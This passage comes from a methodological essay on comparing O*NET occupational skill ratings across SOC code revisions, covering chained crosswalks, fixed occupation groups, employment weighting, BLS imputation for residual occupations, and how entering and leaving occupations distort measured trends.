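In the earlier example, A and D each contributed 20 jobs to E, so their ratings of 3 and 5 should count equally and average 4. The script would carry all 100 of A's jobs into C and give A five times the weight of D, for an average of 3.33. The error is easy to overlook because 3.33 is still a plausible rating between 3 and 5.

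Errors accumulate when crosswalks are chained. Every crosswalk reflects judgments about which occupations correspond, and some of those judgments will be wrong or debatable. If each table linked 97% of occupations correctly and the errors were independent, about 91% would come through three tables correctly and 89% through four. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has measured the tables' real error rates.

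### What weights assume

Replacing the zeros and ones with shares seems like an obvious improvement. Let *w*ᵢⱼ be the share of the jobs in old occupation *i* that go to new occupation *j*, so that the shares for each old occupation add up to 1. For a chain of two steps, the share of *i* that ends up in *k* is

*w*ᵢₖ = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ*w*ⱼₖ

where the sum runs over all the intermediate occupations *j*. In the earlier example, A would have a weight of 0.8 on B and 0.2 on E, which is much more informative than two ones. (Where the shares should come from is a separate problem.)

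But the formula uses the same *w*ⱼₖ for every job in *j*, whichever occupation the job came from. Using it means assuming that once jobs from different occupations have merged, they all divide in the same proportions at the next step.

A chained crosswalk can misclassify many people when occupations are merged and later separated. For example, O*NET once rated accountants and auditors separately and now rates them together. Suppose a future list separated them again, and 80% of the people in the combined occupation were accountants. The last step of the chain would assign 80% of each group to accountants and 20% to auditors, regardless of their original code. It would therefore reclassify 80% of the original auditors as accountants, even though all of them would still be auditors.

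This assumption matters only if an intermediate occupation has several origins and several destinations, as when occupations merge and the merged occupation later splits. It makes no difference when an occupation splits and one of the pieces later merges with another occupation, because the whole piece maps to a single code. Mergers followed by splits could occur in the O*NET lists because the large cut in the number of occupations in 2006 was followed by new subdivisions in 2009 and SOC splits in 2010. A researcher can find the affected occupations by looking for 2006 and 2009 codes that link to more than one earlier code and more than one later code.

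If there are only a few, checking them by hand is probably best. The official definitions will often show where the jobs went, as they would for accountants and auditors.

### Merging connected codes into fixed groups

The alternative to finding a single successor for each occupation is to combine occupations into groups until no links run between groups. A links forward to B and E. E links back to A and D. D links forward to E, which is already included, so the group is complete. It contains A and D from the old list and B and E from the new one.

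The false increase and the false decrease are both gone. On the old list, 100 jobs at level 3 and 20 jobs at level 5 average 3.33. On the new list, B has 80 jobs at level 3 and E has 40 jobs that average level 4, which also gives 3.33.

The crosswalks form a graph in which each code on each list is a point and each crosswalk row is a line between two points. A fixed occupation group is a connected component of this graph, meaning all the points that one can reach from one another by following lines in either direction. Standard software finds these components quickly, even with all five O*NET lists at once. Duplicate paths no longer matter, but lost codes remain a problem because a missing link can leave an occupation outside the group where it belongs.

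Groups can become very large. Even a single link joins two occupations, and a plain crosswalk does not show whether that link represents half of the workers or a handful. Residual occupations are especially likely to create large groups, because a revision can move workers from one "all other" category into several named occupations. Each additional list can enlarge the groups but never split them. A study that extends to the 2019 list has to combine fast food workers and counter attendants, which were separate in the 2010 list, because O*NET merged them. It must also combine kindergarten and elementary special education teachers, which are separate in the new list, because the old list had one code for both.

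Computer occupations show what this costs. Network systems and data communications analysts, whom the 2010 SOC split among five occupations, end up in a group with every other occupation connected to those five:

| 2000 SOC | 2010 SOC |
|---|---|
| Network systems and data communications analysts | Information security analysts |
| Computer systems analysts | Web developers |
| Network and computer systems administrators | Computer network support specialists |
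| | Computer network architects |
| | Computer systems analysts |
| | Network and computer systems administrators |

Three old occupations and six new ones become a single group. The main loss is the separate comparison for computer systems analysts, who have a code on both lists and are combined with the others only because some of them were reclassified as computer network architects. Little is lost for web developers, since the 2000 SOC did not separate them and so gives no earlier data of their own to compare.

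Suppose computer systems analysts made up a third of the group, and the level of Programming they needed rose by 0.6 while the other occupations stayed the same. The group's average would rise by 0.2. A change that might be worth reporting for one occupation would be hard to tell from noise in the group's average, and the researcher could not say which occupation it came from.

A reasonable compromise is to ignore links when there is evidence that they involve very few workers. For instance, if only 2% of computer systems analysts moved to the new code, keeping the two codes separate would introduce a small error but preserve a useful comparison. The groups are then no longer strictly fixed, so a study that does this should report its cutoff and check whether a different one changes the results.

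### Occupation groups that reach back to 1977

Many economists use a ready-made set of groups instead of building their own. The best-known is occ1990dd, which David Autor and David Dorn introduced in 2013. It is based on the occupation codes of the 1990 census rather than the SOC, because researchers who study wages and employment over several decades depend on census records. Autor and colleagues revised it in 2024, and the current extension has 306 groups.

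A recent study shows how far back such a scheme can reach. Vestrelli and Fronzetti Colladon (2026), in *Occupational Uniqueness and Wage Growth*, compared the tasks in the 1977 edition of the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* with those in O*NET release 23.0, from 2018. The two sources have completely different codes, and the dictionary is far more detailed, so a chain between them would be hopelessly tangled. Vestrelli and Fronzetti Colladon assigned the occupations in both to the 306 groups instead:

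| | 1977 dictionary | O*NET 23.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation codes | 12,374 | 974 |
| Task statements | 114,873 | 20,024 |
| Groups with task data | 303 | 305 |
| Average number of codes per group | 41 | 3 |

The balanced panel, which keeps only groups with data from both sources, has 302 groups, or nearly 99% of the scheme. This coverage is remarkably high for a comparison over 41 years, and it was possible because the groups are broad. A group can stay in the panel even if most of the specific jobs inside it have disappeared and others have replaced them, and this turnover will look like a change in the group's tasks.

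Vestrelli and Fronzetti Colladon examined whether occupations are becoming more alike. They measured "task diffusion" as the number of occupations in which a task appears, and an occupation's "uniqueness" as the extent to which its tasks do not overlap with those of other occupations. They found that tasks became more widely shared between 1977 and 2018. Manual tasks were the most specific to particular occupations in 1977, but by 2018 cognitive tasks were. Wages grew faster in occupations that became more unique. Adding tasks that were already common elsewhere was associated with slower wage growth, and adding distinctive tasks with faster growth. These findings are associations, as the researchers acknowledge, and do not show that uniqueness raises wages.

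This comparison required fixed groups, but they were not enough. The dictionary averages about 380 task statements per group and O*NET about 66, and the two follow different writing conventions. If O*NET describes work in broader terms, its tasks will match more occupations and seem more widely shared, even if the work is the same. To address this, Vestrelli and Fronzetti Colladon first standardized the wording and removed duplicates, which reduced 134,897 distinct statements to 98,937. They then used a language model's numerical representations of the statements to find tasks with similar meanings.

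The task statements "Counts bananas" and "Counts or weighs and bundles items" scored below 0.6 for similarity, although the researchers judged that they describe the same underlying activity. The researchers checked the closest candidates by hand to find such cases, including specific tasks that had been absorbed into broader statements. The finding that tasks became more widely shared depends on how well the statements were matched, and the occupation groups do not protect against matching errors.

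The grouping also affects what uniqueness means. If two O*NET occupations in the same group share a task, the study counts one occupation with that task, where a finer scheme would count two. Since the groups are the same in both years, this cannot create a trend the way a revised occupation list could. But the results describe overlap among about 300 broad occupations, which may differ from overlap among O*NET's 974.

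### Harmonized census codes and conversion factors

IPUMS, which distributes census and survey records in a consistent format, takes a related approach by recoding workers from different years into the categories of a single census. According to IPUMS's *ACS Occupation Codes (OCC)*, one version uses the 1950 categories for every census year, and another, OCC1990, uses a simplified form of the 1990 categories. IPUMS suggests OCC1990 for research on 1980 and later, partly because the census codes changed so much in 2000 that they no longer fit the 1950 categories well.

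A harmonized list of this type is more convenient than connected groups but less strict. Its categories come from one year's list, and every later code has to go into one of them. If a later occupation contains jobs from two of the 1990 categories, assigning it to either one misclassifies some workers, whereas connected groups would combine the two categories. The harmonized list is often good enough for studying long-run employment trends, because the misclassified workers may be few. It is riskier for studying small changes in ratings, since O*NET's ratings would have to be converted one more time.

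Researchers who combine O*NET with recent survey records may not need to go back to 1990. IPUMS's *Codes for Occupation SOC (OCCSOC) in the 2000 Census* provides a crosswalk of SOC-based codes from 2000 onward and describes the changes between sets of years. However, the American Community Survey, an annual Census Bureau household survey, switched to the 2018 SOC with its 2018 sample, more than two years before O*NET did. Its 2012 to 2017 samples also combine some 2010 SOC codes to protect confidentiality, so a detailed O*NET occupation may have no separate counterpart in them.

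Neither groups nor harmonized codes measure how many workers moved from one code to another. The most direct way to find out is dual coding, in which coders classify the same workers under both the old and the new list. If *n*ᵢ workers have old code *i*, and *n*ᵢⱼ of them also receive new code *j*, the conversion factor is

*c*ᵢⱼ = *n*ᵢⱼ / *n*ᵢ

If 1,000 workers have the same old code and 900 of them receive one new code while 100 receive another, the factors are 0.9 and 0.1. Multiplying old employment counts by these factors estimates employment under the new codes. Dual coding can also link two distant code lists directly, which avoids the assumption that jobs from different old codes split in the same proportions. With dual-coded records, the auditors in the earlier example would still be coded as auditors.

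The Bureau of Labor Statistics provides crosswalks and conversion factors for the federal household survey, which adopted occupation codes based on the 2000 SOC in January 2003. Adjusting for the new codes is worthwhile even when comparing broad categories. The Mumford Center compared the 1990 and 2000 censuses and found that the new codes placed a larger number of detailed occupations in the managerial or professional category. An unadjusted comparison would therefore exaggerate the growth of managerial and professional work.

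Conversion factors are estimated from a sample of workers, and they become less reliable for years further from when the sample was taken. For example, an occupation that was 10% web developers in 2003 was not 10% web developers in 1985. Factors for small occupations are also less reliable, because an estimate based on 30 workers is very imprecise. The bureau reconstructed some employment series for earlier years, but its detailed occupation series on the new codes go back only to 2000.

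For O*NET, dual coding can help with the weights but not with the ratings. A factor of 0.1 means that a tenth of the workers in an old occupation belong in a new one. Neither the factor nor O*NET's files show whether those workers needed more Programming than the rest, because the files have only one average for the whole old occupation.

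## Carrying ratings across occupations that split, merge or have no data

A researcher who has matched the codes still has to combine the ratings. When two old occupations merge, the figure to compare with the new rating is an average over all the workers in both. If old occupation *i* has *n*ᵢ workers and a rating of *r*ᵢ, the combined rating is

*R* = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*r*ᵢ, where *w*ᵢ = *n*ᵢ / Σⱼ *n*ⱼ

The formula also works for splits, where the researcher averages the new occupations' ratings to get one comparable with the old rating. O*NET has no worker counts, so the result depends partly on the weights the researcher chooses.

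If a study uses weights *v*ᵢ instead of the true *w*ᵢ, the error is Σᵢ(*v*ᵢ − *w*ᵢ)*r*ᵢ. For two occupations, this reduces to (*v*₁ − *w*₁)(*r*₁ − *r*₂). The error is zero if both occupations have the same rating, even if the weights are wrong. If the ratings are two points apart, a weight that is off by 0.2 changes the result by 0.4.

Nursing shows how large the error can get. The 2010 SOC divided registered nurses into four occupations, and Watson reports how many people worked in each in May 2012. The skill levels in the last column are invented:

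| 2010 SOC occupation | Employment | Employment weight | Equal weight | Invented level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered nurses | 2,633,980 | 0.948 | 0.25 | 4 |
| Nurse practitioners | 105,780 | 0.038 | 0.25 | 5 |
| Nurse anesthetists | 34,180 | 0.012 | 0.25 | 5 |
| Nurse midwives | 5,710 | 0.002 | 0.25 | 5 |

Employment weights give an average of 4.05, and equal weights give 4.75. If the original occupation had a rating of 4.05, a researcher who took an unweighted average of the four new ones would conclude that nursing had become 0.70 points more demanding, even though nothing had changed.

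The combined rating also depends on which year's employment weights are used. Suppose two merged occupations have ratings of 3 and 5 at both dates, and their shares of the workers go from half each to a quarter and three quarters. With each year's own weights, the combined rating rises from 4.0 to 4.5 because of a real shift in employment, even though neither occupation's rating changed. To measure within-occupation change, the researcher should apply the same weights at both dates and check whether the earlier and later weights give similar answers.

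According to the *Technical Notes for May 2010 OES Estimates*, employment counts from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' employer survey exclude the self-employed and most of agriculture. For its employment projections, the bureau adds these workers from the household survey, which uses broader occupation codes. It then divides the broad codes using proportions from the employer survey, according to its *Employment Projections* methods page. This assumes that self-employed workers are spread across detailed occupations in the same way as employees, which is doubtful in fields where many people work for themselves.

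### How the Bureau of Labor Statistics fills the gaps

In 2021 the bureau published a procedure for attaching O*NET ratings to every occupation in its employment projections, which use the same codes as OEWS. It designed the procedure to join ratings and employment at one point in time. Comparisons across revisions run into the same gaps, though, and most of the rules carry over. This is how the bureau's 2019 occupations lined up with O*NET's 2019 list:

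| Relation to O*NET | Bureau occupations | O*NET occupations | Share of employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one match | 698 | 698 | 87.4% |
| Permanent combination of SOC occupations | 8 | 17 | 2.0% |
| Temporary combination during the switch to the 2018 SOC | 34 | 90 | 8.5% |
| Remaining residual occupations | 50 | 34 | 2.0% |

These rows cover all 790 of the bureau's occupations. The bureau also separately counts combinations that include a residual occupation (3 of the 8 permanent combinations and 19 of the 34 temporary ones), but the rows already include them. Those combinations and the remaining residual occupations together account for about 7% of employment.

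Fifty-two of the matched occupations also have O*NET subdivisions with their own data, for a total of 84 subdivisions. The bureau drops the subdivisions and uses only the rating for the occupation whose code ends in .00. For example, it uses the rating for chief executives but not the one for chief sustainability officers.

Dropping the subdivisions wastes data, but it is probably the right choice for comparisons over time. O*NET added many subdivisions in 2009, and averaging all ratings whose codes share the same six digits would let those additions change the result. If an occupation rated 4.0 gained one subdivision rated 5.0, the plain average would jump to 4.5. Using only the .00 rating avoids this jump, but it assumes that rating describes the whole occupation well enough.

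**Permanent combinations.** Employers' answers do not always distinguish similar occupations, so in May 2017 OEWS began to publish some of them together. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Upcoming occupational and industry aggregations in the May 2017 Occupational Employment Statistics* lists these combinations, including buyers and purchasing agents, which covers three detailed occupations. To average the three O*NET ratings, the bureau weights them by employment in May 2016, the last year with separate counts. The weights are 0.03 for buyers of farm products, 0.26 for other wholesale and retail buyers, and 0.71 for other purchasing agents.

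These weights will become less accurate over time, since the OEWS program expects to keep the combinations. Using them with 2025 data would mean assuming that the proportions had not changed in nine years.

**Temporary combinations.** The bureau had no counts in 2021 for occupations that were new in the 2018 SOC, so it gave each part of a combination the same weight. Sometimes it had to use both employment counts and equal weights. For example, supervisors of transportation and material moving workers are a permanent combination. Based on 2016 employment, supervisors of laborers and hand movers got a weight of 0.48, and supervisors of machine and vehicle operators got 0.52. The 2018 SOC then split the second occupation into three, so each of those got a third of 0.52, or about 0.17. The division of about half the total weight is therefore a guess.

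OEWS has since published separate employment for most of the new occupations, so researchers can now weight most of the temporary combinations by employment. There is little reason to keep using the equal weights, which were a stopgap.

### Residual occupations

The bureau estimates ratings for residual occupations from the ratings of their neighbors in the SOC. It ignores the ratings of any subdivisions inside the residual occupation, such as quantitative analysts and fraud examiners in "financial specialists, all other." Nobody knows what share of the workers those subdivisions cover, and O*NET chose them because they were new and emerging, so they are a poor sample of everyone else in the category.

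The bureau then takes an employment-weighted average of related occupations. If the residual code does not end in 99, the related occupations are the others in the same broad occupation. "Counselors, all other" (21-1019) gets these weights:

| Occupation that supplies the rating | Weight |
|---|---|
| Educational, guidance, and career counselors | 0.40 |
| Mental health counselors | 0.23 |
| Substance abuse and behavioral disorder counselors | 0.15 |
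| Rehabilitation counselors | 0.14 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 0.08 |

If the code ends in 99, the bureau averages ratings across the whole minor group. It fills in these occupations last because the minor group may contain other residual occupations that need ratings first.

Imputing ratings is reasonable for a snapshot and lets a study include every worker, but it is much less useful for measuring change. An imputed rating contains no information about workers in the residual occupation, so any trend in it comes from neighboring occupations.

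The rating imputed to a residual occupation can even move in the wrong direction. Suppose a group has two named occupations of equal size, rated 3 and 4, so the residual occupation gets their average, 3.5. A revision then moves some workers out of the residual occupation into a new named occupation, which is rated 5 and is the same size as each of the other two. The named occupations now average 4, so the residual occupation's imputed rating rises by half a point. But if the workers who left were more skilled than those who stayed, the residual occupation's true average fell.

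A study of change over time should therefore report its results with and without imputed occupations. (Leaving them out altogether creates a different bias.)

### Older lists, where only the subdivisions have ratings

The 2010 and earlier lists need an extra step for occupations that O*NET subdivides, such as nuclear technicians in 2009, because OEWS has no employment counts for the subdivisions. The bureau therefore uses counts from the 1998 employer survey, the last before the survey adopted the SOC. O*NET built its first occupation list from that survey's list, so some of O*NET's subdivisions match an occupation with a 1998 count.

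When all of an occupation's subdivisions match, their 1998 proportions become the weights. For example, police patrol officers get a weight of 0.83, and sheriffs and deputy sheriffs get 0.17. When none match, each of the *J* subdivisions gets a weight of 1/*J*.

Jewelers and precious stone and metal workers (51-9071) are a partial match. O*NET's 2010 list had three subdivisions: jewelers, gem and diamond workers, and precious metal workers. The 1998 survey also divided the occupation's 36,710 workers into three groups, but only one group, the 1,100 gem and diamond workers, corresponds to an O*NET subdivision. Its weight is 1,100 / 36,710, or 0.03. The bureau divides the remaining weight equally between the other two subdivisions, which gives them 0.49 each (0.485 before rounding).

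With invented levels of 5 for gem and diamond workers, 3 for jewelers and 4 for precious metal workers, the combined level depends heavily on the weights:

| Choice of weights | Gem and diamond workers | Jewelers | Precious metal workers | Combined level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights for all three | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 4.00 |
| The bureau's weights | 0.030 | 0.485 | 0.485 | 3.54 |
| If jewelers were really 80% of the total | 0.030 | 0.800 | 0.170 | 3.23 |

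Equal weights would give a result 0.46 points above the bureau's. The occupation with the highest level has only 1,100 workers, and knowing that one count is enough to remove the error. Uncertainty about how many of the other workers are jewelers could still change the result by 0.3 points, so a researcher who finds a change of that size for this occupation should try several sets of weights before believing it.

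Weights from 1998 also don't reflect any growth since then. The 2010 list divides detectives and criminal investigators into five subdivisions. Police detectives get a weight of 0.71 and criminal investigators 0.29. The other three, including intelligence analysts, get zero, so their ratings could double without changing the combined figure. The bureau acknowledges that this step takes some judgment. The method may still be the best available for comparing 2000-based with 2010-based ratings, and the bureau notes that researchers can apply it to the 2000 SOC as well.

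### Why the employer survey published temporary codes

OEWS needs a very large sample to produce figures for small occupations and small areas. It surveys employers twice a year and pools six rounds, or panels, covering three years. When the SOC changes, the older panels still carry the old codes:

| Estimates | Panels coded to the old SOC | Panels coded to the new SOC |
|---|---|---|
| May 2010 | 4 (2000 SOC) | 2 (2010 SOC) |
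| May 2011 | 2 | 4 |
| May 2012 | 0 | 6 |
| May 2019 | 4 (2010 SOC) | 2 (2018 SOC) |
| May 2020 | 2 | 4 |
| May 2021 | 0 | 6 |

The panel counts for the second transition come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Implementing the 2018 SOC in the OEWS program*.

Mergers cause no trouble here because the bureau could add up the old answers, as it could when the 2010 SOC joined photographic process workers and photographic processing machine operators. Splits are harder because the old forms lack the needed detail. An employer who reported 50 registered nurses in 2008, for example, did not report how many were nurse practitioners. Watson describes two ways around this. The bureau could recombine the new answers under the old definition, as it did for nurses. Where that was impossible, it created a temporary occupation, such as "information security analysts, web developers, and computer network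 architects", which pooled those three new occupations with the old one they had wholly or partly come from.

Some temporary occupations had the same title as a 2010 SOC occupation but covered different jobs. The bureau marked them with an asterisk and a temporary code in the May 2010 release. A researcher who matched that release by title would get the wrong employment count and so the wrong weight.

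Pooling also makes a sudden change of definition look like a gradual trend. Suppose an occupation has 100,000 workers under the old definition and 160,000 under the new one. As each year's panels replace a third of the sample, the published figures would be roughly 120,000, then 140,000, then 160,000. Something like this happened to market research analysts, whose new code also included marketing specialists. Watson finds that their published employment rose from 226,410 in May 2009 to 392,740 in May 2012.

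A revision can affect an occupation even if it only edits the definition. The 2010 SOC clarified that administrative assistants who do not do executive-level work belong with ordinary secretaries. Over the same three years, employment of executive secretaries and executive assistants fell by 41% and employment of other secretaries rose by 16%, while office employment as a whole fell by only 4%. Watson suggests that employers were reporting the same people under a different heading. The ratings for both occupations might still be comparable, but an average weighted by each year's employment would shift toward ordinary secretaries even if nobody's work had changed.

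The safest weights for a comparison across the 2010 revision therefore come from May 2009 or earlier, or from May 2012 or later. For the 2018 revision, the weights to avoid are those from May 2019 and May 2020.

### What O*NET did with its own ratings

O*NET faced the same problem each time it adopted a new SOC. For release 15.1, the first with the 2010 list, it carried over the data for 838 occupations unchanged. For six others, including human resources specialists and computer network architects, it aggregated ratings from one or more older occupations. For these six, it left out task ratings, education and training data, and details such as standard errors. It also flagged a merged rating as "not relevant" if any of the source occupations had that flag. A researcher who drops flagged values will lose some ratings for skills that matter to most of the workers in a merged occupation.

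O*NET did this on a larger scale in release 25.1, the first with the 2019 list. Of the 923 occupations on which it planned to collect data, 821 had ratings from the regular program. Another 53 had ratings that O*NET aggregated from their predecessors on the 2010 list, and 49 had task statements but no ratings for skills or abilities. The data source column labels the 53 "Analyst - Transition." This is a little misleading, because the numbers are older ratings under new codes, not new judgments by analysts.

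O*NET did not give its weights in the release notes. For occupations that merged, a researcher can average the separate ratings from release 25.0, weighted by employment, and compare the result with O*NET's figure.

Splits are a bigger worry. An occupation with a single predecessor can only inherit that predecessor's rating, which creates false stability. In the nursing example, all four new occupations would start with the old rating of 4.05. A comparison across the revision would count four cases of no change, although nobody has measured anything new. Once each occupation gets its own rating, the data would show a false jump from 4.05 to 5 for nurse practitioners and a false drop to 4 for registered nurses.

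Judicial law clerks are probably a real case. They were among the six aggregated occupations in release 15.1, and the 2010 SOC moved clerks who work for lawyers out of the occupation. In the employer survey, the occupation's mean wage rose by about 25% between May 2009 and May 2012, compared with 5% for all occupations. Watson takes this as a sign that the reclassified clerks had earned less than those who remained. If O*NET's rating came from the old category, it described a noticeably different group of workers from the one in the new category.

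It is best to treat transitional ratings as missing. When the successors of a split have their own ratings, the researcher can average them with employment weights and compare the result with the old occupation as a single observation. O*NET always meant the transitional data to be temporary. By release 31.0, in August 2026, it had data from job holders or experts for 912 occupations, so at most 11 of the 53 could still lack such data. Comparisons that begin with release 25.1 will still include all 53, and many of the changes they show will come from replacing a borrowed rating with a measured one.

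### Borrowing ratings from occupations with similar wages

A missing rating can also come from occupations other than SOC neighbors. In *On Job Requirements, Skill, and Wages*, a 2019 working paper from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Dey and Loewenstein joined O*NET ratings to wages and employment from the employer survey. When an occupation had no O*NET data, they used the characteristics of the occupations most similar to it in wages. To predict wages from bundles of job requirements, they sorted occupations into 15 large groups with a regression tree, a method that repeatedly divides the occupations into smaller groups.

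Using wages to fill in missing skill requirements makes sense when the study is about wages, because errors in the imputed skills are then less likely to distort the wage predictions much. But the method is partly circular, because requirements filled in from wages will tend to look like better predictors of wages than they are.

The method seems riskier for a study of skills. In May 2012, web developers earned $66,100 on average and magnetic resonance imaging technologists $65,410. Matching on wages alone could give either occupation the other's rating for Programming. If an occupation's relative pay changed over time, it would also be matched to different occupations, and its imputed skills would change as a result. Neighboring SOC occupations are at least supposed to involve related work, so they are the better default for comparing skills.

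### The bureau's own skills data

Since 2024 the Bureau of Labor Statistics has published skill scores for every occupation in its projections, giving researchers a version of O*NET with the gaps filled. Its *Skills Data* page, last updated in August 2026, lists 17 skills, from adaptability to writing and reading. Each score averages several O*NET descriptors, and the first edition used 104 descriptors across the 17 skills. The bureau uses importance ratings and some work context ratings that have a similar five-point scale, but does not use level ratings.

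Residual occupations get an employment-weighted average of their SOC neighbors' scores, as in the 2021 procedure. The first edition also had 38 non-residual occupations for which O*NET lacked the data needed. For each of these, the bureau used the scores of the first occupation on O*NET's list of related occupations. That list is based on similar duties, similar job titles and expert review. The borrowed scores are more specific than a group average, but their accuracy depends on how good that single match is.

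The Bureau of Labor Statistics used another rule for its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, published with the August 2026 projections. The categories combine five existing sets of scores for 831 occupations. Of the 4,155 scores needed, 211 were missing, so the bureau predicted them from the occupation's other scores and its major group. This affected 75 occupations (9%), and the bureau warns that both the crosswalks and the imputation can change an occupation's category.

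The skills data are convenient for describing the present but are not a time series. When the bureau estimated how the average importance of each skill would change between 2023 and 2033, it kept every occupation's score fixed and changed only the employment weights, so the estimates exclude any change within occupations. The largest projected increase was 0.70%, for science, and the average across the 17 skills was 0.17%.

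The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Top skills by major occupational group*, from the August 2026 edition, ranks adaptability, attention to detail and interpersonal skills highest across all occupations. Comparing its underlying scores with those of the 2024 edition would mix the effects of updated O*NET ratings, new employment weights and possibly different imputations. Even small differences in imputation could matter. Suppose two editions treated the occupations in temporary combinations differently, and this moved their scores by an average of 0.1 points. Those occupations account for 8.5% of employment, so the national average would move by 0.0085 points. On a score of 3, that is nearly 0.3%, more than the average change the bureau projects from ten years of shifting employment.

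## How unmatched occupations and uneven groups change measured trends

Even with well-matched codes and sensible weights, some occupations in one release will have no counterpart in the other. Including them can create a false trend, and dropping them can hide a real one. The size of the error depends on how many workers these occupations employ and how much their ratings differ from those of other occupations.

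### Coverage in codes and coverage in workers

Studies usually report match coverage as a share of codes. Chen and colleagues, for example, estimate that 86% of O*NET occupations stayed the same. For claims about the workforce, the share of workers matters more, and the two shares can differ widely because occupations vary in size. In May 2012 there were about 460 times as many registered nurses as nurse midwives, but failing to match either occupation reduces the number of matched codes by one.

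Suppose a list has 1,000 occupations, and the 20 largest employ 40% of workers. If only those 20 fail to match, the match covers 98% of codes but 60% of workers. If instead 300 tiny occupations that together employ 2% of workers fail to match, it covers 70% of codes but 98% of workers.

In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' comparison of its own occupations with O*NET's, the 34 temporary combinations make up 4% of the bureau's occupations but 8.5% of employment. The 50 remaining residual occupations make up 6% of occupations and 2% of employment. A study that drops the temporary combinations therefore loses fewer codes than one that drops the residual occupations, but about four times as many workers.

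A low match rate between occupation codes can be fairly harmless. Hosseinioun and colleagues could link only 542 of O*NET's 968 rated occupations (56%) to the household survey. This does not mean that they lost 44% of workers, because the survey uses broader codes and people in many of the unlinked occupations probably still count under a related one.

High coverage can also hide a gap in the field a study is about. *The Delegation Divide* (2026), which maps tasks on O*NET's 2019 list to an international classification, found that only four of the list's 1,016 titles have no predecessor on the 2010 list, so coverage is 99.6%. The four are penetration testers, information security engineers, digital forensics analysts and blockchain engineers. Leaving them out would hardly affect a study of the whole workforce but would be a serious problem for a study of cybersecurity. Another 97 titles count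 as matched even though each has several predecessors rather than one.

### Three sources of change in an average

Comparing the average rating in two releases mixes real changes in ratings with changes in which occupations are on the list. A little algebra separates them. Let *C*₀ and *C*₁ be the average ratings of the continuing occupations in the earlier and later years. Let *L*₀ be the earlier average of the occupations that leave, and ℓ their share of all occupations in that year. Let *E*₁ be the later average of the occupations that enter, and *e* their share of all occupations in the later year. The two overall averages are then

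*M*₀ = (1 − ℓ)*C*₀ + ℓ*L*₀ = *C*₀ + ℓ(*L*₀ − *C*₀)

*M*₁ = (1 − *e*)*C*₁ + *eE*₁ = *C*₁ + *e*(*E*₁ − *C*₁)

Subtracting the first from the second gives

*M*₁ − *M*₀ = (*C*₁ − *C*₀) + *e*(*E*₁ − *C*₁) − ℓ(*L*₀ − *C*₀)

The overall change equals the change among continuing occupations, plus the entrants' share times their gap from the continuing occupations in the later year, minus the leavers' share times their gap from the continuing occupations in the earlier year.

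For example, suppose 900 occupations have a rating of 3.00 in both years, and 100 new ones enter with a rating of 4.00. No occupation's rating has changed, so the first term is zero. The entrants make up a tenth of the later list and their gap is 1.00, so the average rises from 3.00 to 3.10. The average also rises by 0.10 if a list of 1,000 occupations loses 100 rated 2.00 and the other 900 are all rated 3.00.

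The terms can also cancel out. If the average rating of the 900 continuing occupations rose from 3.00 to 3.10 and the 100 entrants averaged 2.10, the overall average would stay at 3.00. A researcher looking only at the overall average would miss the rise among continuing occupations.

The same formula works with employment weights if ℓ and *e* are shares of workers. If the 100 entrants rated 4.00 employ only 1% of workers, the average rises by 0.01 instead of 0.10. But with employment weights, *C*₁ − *C*₀ also includes the effect of workers moving between continuing occupations. If *w*ᵢ is occupation *i*'s share of the workers in continuing occupations, that term splits exactly into two sums:

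*C*₁ − *C*₀ = Σᵢ *w̄*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ₁ − *r*ᵢ₀) + Σᵢ *r̄*ᵢ(*w*ᵢ₁ − *w*ᵢ₀)

A bar means the average of the two years. Only the first sum measures within-occupation change.

Even the rise of 0.01 may not be real. If the workers in a new occupation were previously classified in an older one, the older occupation's rating should have included them, and it should change when they are moved out. Splits and mergers don't change an employment-weighted average as long as every rating is an accurate average over the jobs it covers, but they can easily change an unweighted average, as in the nursing example.

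### Which occupations gained data between 2005 and 2019

New occupations would do little harm if they were a random sample of all work, because their average gap would be close to zero. They are not. When Hosseinioun and colleagues chained O*NET's crosswalks to link 2005 codes with those used in 2019, they found that the occupations with newly added skill data were concentrated in a few groups. The groups that gained most were computer and mathematical, engineering, health, management, and business occupations. (The caption of their chart gives the later year as 2010, while the text says 2019. The caption probably means the 2010 occupation list, which the 2019 data use.)

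This matters for their findings on skill levels. They divide O*NET's skills, abilities and areas of knowledge, all of which they call skills, by how widely occupations need them. "General" skills, such as Critical Thinking, are needed in almost every occupation. Specialized skills are either "nested," such as Programming and Biology, which tend to appear in jobs that also need many general skills, or "un-nested," such as Repairing and Static Strength, which don't. Between 2005 and 2019, levels of general and nested skills rose across occupations, while levels of un-nested skills fell.

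Adding computer, health and management occupations to the list would probably move the averages in the same directions. In the later data, the average level of Repairing is 1.02. Suppose 100 of the 968 occupations were new and had an average level of 0.20. The other 868 would then average 1.11, so the new occupations alone would have lowered the overall average by about 0.09, even if nobody's work involved any less repairing than before.

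### Did the skill structure become more nested?

The broadest historical finding of Hosseinioun and colleagues is that the whole structure of skills became more nested, and they warn that this may create barriers to moving into better jobs. Nestedness is a concept from ecology. In a perfectly nested set of occupations, the skills of any occupation are a subset of the skills of every occupation that needs more of them. To measure it, they converted the skill levels into a table of yes-or-no links between 120 skills and 968 occupations, which has 33,865 links, or 29% of those possible. They then calculated four measures:

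| Measure | Definition | 2005 | 2019 | More nested if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard score | For two occupations, the number of skills only the first needs times the number only the second needs, averaged over all pairs | 438.67 | 356.4 | Lower |
| Temperature | How far unexpected links and gaps lie from a perfectly nested pattern, from 0 to 100 | 40.07 | 31.89 | Lower |
| NODF | The average percentage of the links of the less connected member of a pair that the other member shares; pairs with equal numbers of links score zero | 39.06 | 41.72 | Higher |
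| *N*c | The total number of shared links, added over all pairs | 573,873 | 651,030 | Higher |

All four measures changed in the direction of more nesting, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because they also respond to other things. Mariani, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Nestedness in complex networks*, warn that nearly every such measure depends on a network's size, its density (the share of possible links that exist) and how unevenly the links are spread. They consider it necessary to compare networks with randomized ones before comparing networks of different size or density with each other.

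*N*c is the weakest evidence. It is a raw total, so adding an occupation can raise it but never lower it. The size of the reported total suggests that it counts, for every pair of skills, the occupations that need both. An occupation that needs *d* skills contains *d*(*d* − 1)/2 pairs, so

*N*c = Σ *d*(*d* − 1)/2

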